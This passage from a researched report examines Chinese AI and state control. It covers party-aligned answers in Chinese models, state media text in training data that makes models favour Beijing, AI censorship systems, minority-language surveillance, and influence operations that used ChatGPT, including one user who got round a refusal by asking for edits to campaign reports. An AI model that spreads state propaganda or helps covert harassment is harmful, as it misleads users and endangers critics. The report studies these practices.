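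Remler relies on CAISI's scores for his claim that ideological alignment with the party is "deepening with every new model". He compares R1, which matched 9.3 percent of talking points in Chinese, with R1-0528, which matched 25.7 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent. But DeepSeek's next model, V3.1, fell back to 12 percent, a figure that appears in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In order of release, the scores in Chinese look like this:

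| Model | Released | CAISI report | Talking points matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | September 2025 | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | September 2025 | 12% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Next-80B | September 2025 | December 2025 | about 14% |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | December 2025 | about 26% |

This list contradicts Remler's claim. Alignment rose sharply once, then fell in DeepSeek's next release. He also compares scores across the two reports, although CAISI warns against this because it had expanded its set of questions. The December report did retest R1-0528, which scored about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking, a model released six months later. In that report, Alibaba's model scored about 12 points lower than Moonshot's, so a model's developer matters as well as its release date.

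CAISI has not published a score for party alignment for more recent models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro but did not include one. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did not cover the subject, and its July 2026 test of Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute covered only hacking ability.

The tests also give conflicting results for English. CAISI's English score for DeepSeek rose from 0.9 percent with R1 to 15.9 percent with R1-0528, whereas the China Media Project found that the update stayed relatively open in English and even improved slightly. Both results may be correct, because an answer can be complete and still repeat a party talking point. English answers are not always freer than Chinese ones, either. In Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem*, the China Media Project asked Alibaba's Qwen whether negative foreign opinion threatened China's security, and the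 English answer followed the party's priorities more closely than the Chinese one.

The problem extends beyond the companies CAISI tested. The ratings company NewsGuard put ten false claims from state-affiliated media to five Chinese models, including Baidu's Ernie, MiniMax and Tencent's Yuanbao. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60 percent of the time. Ten claims are too few for a precise rate, and NewsGuard chose claims it already knew to be false.

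Chinese models can also give slanted answers on subjects that have little to do with China. When the China Media Project asked R1-0528 in English about Donald Trump's complaints against Harvard, it got a detailed answer. Asked in Chinese, the model said that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found in July 2026 that some Chinese models recited China's official positions when asked about rights in other countries. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that DeepSeek gave Estonia's foreign intelligence service a vague answer about the atrocities at Bucha in Ukraine and added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

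Slanted answers are clearly common in newer Chinese models, but the evidence that they are replacing refusals is weaker. The largest count of refusals covers mostly 2023 models, and later tests used different questions and definitions. Consumer apps still refuse questions, as RSF found, while downloadable models more often give the party's answer. Companies have a reason to use both methods, since the approval standard penalizes models that refuse too many permitted questions about China.

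### Party text in foreign models

American models refuse few questions about Chinese politics, but they too absorb the party's message. Waight and colleagues showed how in a study published in Nature in May 2026. They searched a Chinese-language training corpus for state-coordinated media, meaning news text that the Chinese state scripts or curates and many outlets republish, and found matches in 1.64 percent of the corpus. The share is small, but newspapers repeat this text so often, and with so little variation, that a model may learn it unusually well.

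Waight and colleagues trained an open-weight model further on such text to test whether it changes what the model writes. The model's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more positive. This is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between finished models, because the researchers controlled what they added. It does not show how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from such text, since companies keep most of their training data secret.

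Waight and colleagues therefore also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Raters judged the Chinese answer more favorable to Beijing in 75.3 percent of the pairs, compared with about 50 percent expected if language made no difference. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus both showed the effect. A comparison across countries also found that models wrote more favorably about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That result is a correlation, so other differences between the countries could contribute to it.

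The party shapes Chinese-language media for Chinese readers, and foreign developers then train their models on it, as Yang and Roberts had warned. There is no evidence that Beijing planned this. This indirect influence on chatbots weakens, but does not refute, Dubow's argument that they will accidentally reveal the truth. Someone in China with access to GPT-4o could learn what happened at Tiananmen, since the model refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. But if the same person asked in Chinese about the country's current leaders, they would probably get a more favorable answer than an English speaker would.

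## Evidence on how the Chinese state uses AI to censor, watch and persuade

Tests of public chatbots reveal little about the AI tools that officials use, because most of those tools are closed to outsiders. Researchers learn about them from contracts, company filings, leaks and job advertisements. These records may show that an agency planned, bought or used a tool, but they rarely show its effects, such as fewer protests or changed opinions.

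### Facial recognition and protest

The strongest evidence of an effect comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. The four economists took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. From nearly three million government contracts, they picked out 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

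Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether unrest leads police to buy more facial recognition technology. Simply comparing places with more and less unrest could mislead, because police in a tense or fast-growing city might buy more technology anyway. On days when unrest broke out somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether it would also break out in a particular prefecture, an administrative area that usually covers a city and its surroundings. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations, which left the researchers less room to pick the ones that gave a convenient result. They then checked whether police bought more of the technology in the quarter after weather-driven unrest.

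When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread in the data), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the simple comparison and by 0.35 to 0.38 in the weather-based one. Most of the increase came in the quarter right after the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks.

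Beraja and colleagues found that the same weather caused less unrest where police already owned more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought cameras, although cameras alone had no detectable effect. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks also made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

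This part of the study is weaker than the part on purchases. The weather is random, but how much AI police own is not, and well-equipped forces may also have had better informers. If police AI had no effect, chance would still produce a result this large about one time in 20. GDELT also depends on news reports, so a police force that silenced local reporters would appear to have fewer protests. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. That makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

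The companies also benefited. Two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, they had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of nearly 49 percent. The increase included products for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Working for the police evidently didn't stop them from making products that other customers wanted, although a count of products doesn't measure quality.

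The study predates generative AI. Its finding about purchases probably carries over, since police who fear unrest have a similar reason to buy software that reads posts. The size of the effect on protest does not, because facial recognition matches a person in the street to a photograph the state usually already holds, while software that reads posts has to deal with changing slang and the authoritarian data problem.

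### How machines and people divide the work of censorship

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, gives the fullest account of how AI is used to censor text, images and video. It draws on procurement papers, company filings and more than 100 job advertisements for censors. The researchers also showed Chinese models 200 images likely to trigger censorship and found that several layers of the systems restricted the answers. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the work.

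Their records show that Tencent runs a filtering platform called Tianyu on its own services, WeChat and QQ, and sells it to smaller companies. They also show that Baidu sells a similar product, which customers can install on their own servers. The state's delegation of censorship to companies has created this market, and companies can now buy a filter instead of building one.

In Baidu's products, software estimates the probability that each upload breaks a rule. Depending on the score, it blocks the item, limits its spread or holds it for a person to check. Human reviewers handle satire, coded language and anything else that depends on context. The system records each decision and the rule that applied, other staff recheck a sample, and the results are used to train the software further. Platforms can also leave a post online but rank it so low in search results and feeds that few people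 see it.

Platforms still need human censors because they receive so many posts that even the small share software can't settle is a large number. If a platform received 100 million posts a day and its software could settle 99 percent of them, people would still have to read a million. If better software settled 99.5 percent, the platform could cut half of those reviewers, but the rest would still have to read 500,000 posts a day.

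The job advertisements support Law's point about human reviewers. In 2025 employers were still asking for "political acumen" and a strong sense of what might become news. According to the Open Technology Fund, an American group that supports internet freedom, more than 3,000 staffing companies were recruiting and supplying censorship workers that year. Many of these workers earn less than other technology employees, so part of the saving may come from low wages rather than AI.

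Tencent's tools also monitor people, including in private settings. One gives users risk scores based on their behavior and applies heavier penalties to repeat offenders. Another can check group chats, nicknames and internal announcements on workplace platforms.

Much of this information comes from companies describing their own products, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Eefung, a company in Changsha that sells opinion-monitoring software to government clients, claims that one of its tools makes report writing more than ten times as efficient. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the work of online censorship. That is plausible if work means the number of items checked, but they do not say what share AI handles. No one has published a reliable count of censors before and after the new tools arrived, so it is unknown how much labor the tools have saved in total.

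### A leaked dataset and a test of WeChat

In March 2025, Charles Rollet of the technology site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset that gave a more direct view of how censors might use large language models. A security researcher had found it in an unsecured database on a Baidu server. It contained 133,000 examples of Chinese text for a language model to check for sensitive content. The newest entries dated from December 2024.

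Many of the examples would be hard to catch with a list of banned words. One was a complaint about local police extorting money from business owners, and another described a poor rural town where only old people and children remained. The instructions gave high priority to pollution, food safety, financial fraud and labor disputes. They also told the model to look for political satire, including historical comparisons aimed at current leaders.

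The dataset was labeled as being for "public opinion work", a party term that covers censorship and propaganda, which suggests a government customer. Nobody has publicly identified its maker, and the fact that it was stored on a Baidu server does not prove that Baidu was involved. The leak shows that someone was building or testing such a system, but not how accurate the system was or whether a platform used it to delete anything.

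In 2020, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found stronger evidence of deployment, though of older technology. Its researchers sent politically sensitive files between WeChat accounts registered outside China. WeChat analyzed the files and then blocked the same ones for accounts registered in China. Like the Twitter posts in Yang's study, files sent by users abroad thus improved censorship inside China, even though that censorship did not apply to those users.

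### Monitoring minority languages

China's censors have less capable tools in minority languages. The Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in July 2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents from teaching children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. It also requires banned content to be deleted and reported, and asks local governments to detect ethnic tensions early. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could supply enough labor to enforce a law this broad. They expect AI to police speech, learn minority languages from data the state collects, and produce approved content as well as intelligence on people the state wants to watch.

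They consider policing weaker than most observers assume. The models they tested would write hate speech in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian, even though Chinese rules forbid content that incites ethnic hatred. This shows that the companies' safeguards work poorly in those languages. It is weaker evidence about the police, because they may use separate software and because a model that writes forbidden content may still recognize it in someone else's post.

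The state is developing AI for minority languages because companies have little commercial reason to do so. Ryan and colleagues found that it was building tools to analyze public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and was already testing some of them. Tibetan Review describes a laboratory set up by the Ministry of Education that gathers text, audio, video and emojis from minority regions. The laboratory claims to have large databases in more than ten minority languages. Most of this evidence concerns development, and Lopez and Ottinger found that the progress had not reached commercial models. Schooling in Mandarin may eventually matter more than these tools, because children who grow up writing in Mandarin will be easier for existing software to monitor.

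Police can also watch a minority without software that understands its language, by searching phones for known files. In 2023 Human Rights Watch analyzed a list of about 50,000 files that police in Xinjiang used for such searches. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police checked 1.2 million phones in the regional capital, Urumqi, for files on the list. Many of the files that led police to flag a phone were ordinary religious material.

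### Party media's own AI

Party media are building AI products for readers at home. Reuters (2026) reported on June 5 that Xinhuanet, a listed company owned by the Xinhua news agency, planned to invest more than 1.1 billion yuan (over $150 million) in an AI agent called Xinhua Yudian. The company's stock exchange filings describe a tool for studying and spreading Xi Jinping Thought, the party's official name for Xi's political doctrine. The tool draws on Xinhua's own "pure and clean" collection of text and can check whether an official document quotes Xi correctly.

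Xinhua launched the product three weeks later (Xinhua, 2026). It answers questions about the news, traces sources, checks information and drafts articles. The 1.1 billion yuan was a planned investment, and the launch does not show how much Xinhua has spent.

Many of Yudian's functions seem designed for officials, who have to write in the party's language and can get into trouble for misquoting Xi. A tool that helps them avoid mistakes could become popular without persuading anyone. Reuters notes that the party's study app Xuexi Qiangguo, launched in 2019, briefly became the most popular app in Apple's Chinese store. But party organizations had pressed their members to use it, so its popularity isn't good evidence of persuasion either. Xinhua's launch notice for Yudian gives no number of users and no evidence that it changes their views.

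### Covert influence abroad

Outside China the party cannot delete what it dislikes, so its covert operators post their own messages or try to intimidate critics. Before generative AI, they had little success. Google reported that in 2022 it disrupted more than 50,000 instances of activity by Dragonbridge, a large pro-Beijing network on YouTube and other services. Most of the network's channels had no subscribers, and more than 80 percent of its videos had fewer than 100 views.

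Generative AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce and more fluent, but has not clearly made it popular. In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation of likely Chinese origin, which it called "Sneer Review", that used ChatGPT to write posts and then reply to them, to make the posts seem to attract discussion. The operators also used ChatGPT to write their own performance reviews. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR that the operations in that report generally did not get more engagement by using AI.

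Another operation had more success by placing articles in real news outlets. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users generated Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. News sites in Latin America published the articles, some as sponsored content. Publication gave the articles a credibility that fake accounts lack, though OpenAI could not measure how readers responded.

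A year later OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit progress reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The reports described a much wider effort to harass critics of the party, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. They are good evidence that these methods were used but weaker evidence that they worked, since staff have a reason to make their work look effective to their superiors.

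Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a system that collects data on individuals, builds profiles of them and uses AI to write messages suited to each person. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published an account of the 399 pages in August 2025. GoLaxy had gathered information on at least 117 members of the US Congress. The documents also refer to work on Hong Kong and on Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denied the allegations. The documents are strong evidence of a plan and of data collection, but they do not show that personalized messages reached American politicians or changed anyone's vote.

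Taiwan has more direct experience of these operations. Before its presidential election in January 2024, a China-linked group posted a recording, probably AI-generated, in which Terry Gou, who had left the race, seemed to endorse another candidate. Microsoft said it was the first time it had seen a state-linked group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube quickly removed the recording. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most wanted to stop, won anyway, though the operation may still have changed some votes.

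Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.16 million pieces of what it calls controversial information in 2024, up from 1.33 million in 2023. The bureau says China increasingly uses AI to make such material, but its total also includes posts that people wrote, so the increase does not measure AI's contribution. The total covers only material the bureau found and does not measure whether the public believed it.

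Taiwan's government has responded partly by building its own language model. It started the TAIDE project in 2023 so that Taiwanese users would not have to depend on Chinese models, and released a first version in 2024. The developers took a model from the American company Meta and trained it further on Taiwanese text. This gives Taiwan more influence over the model's answers about Taiwanese history and politics. It may also offset some of the state-scripted Chinese text that foreign models are trained on, but it does not stop fake accounts on social media.

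The low engagement in company reports may also understate the influence of these operations, because companies can describe only the ones they catch, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. OpenAI could see the campaign against Takaichi because one participant entered documents about it into ChatGPT. An operator who runs a downloaded Chinese model on a private computer leaves no such record with an American company, and posts that seem to come from ordinary users may never appear in a threat report.
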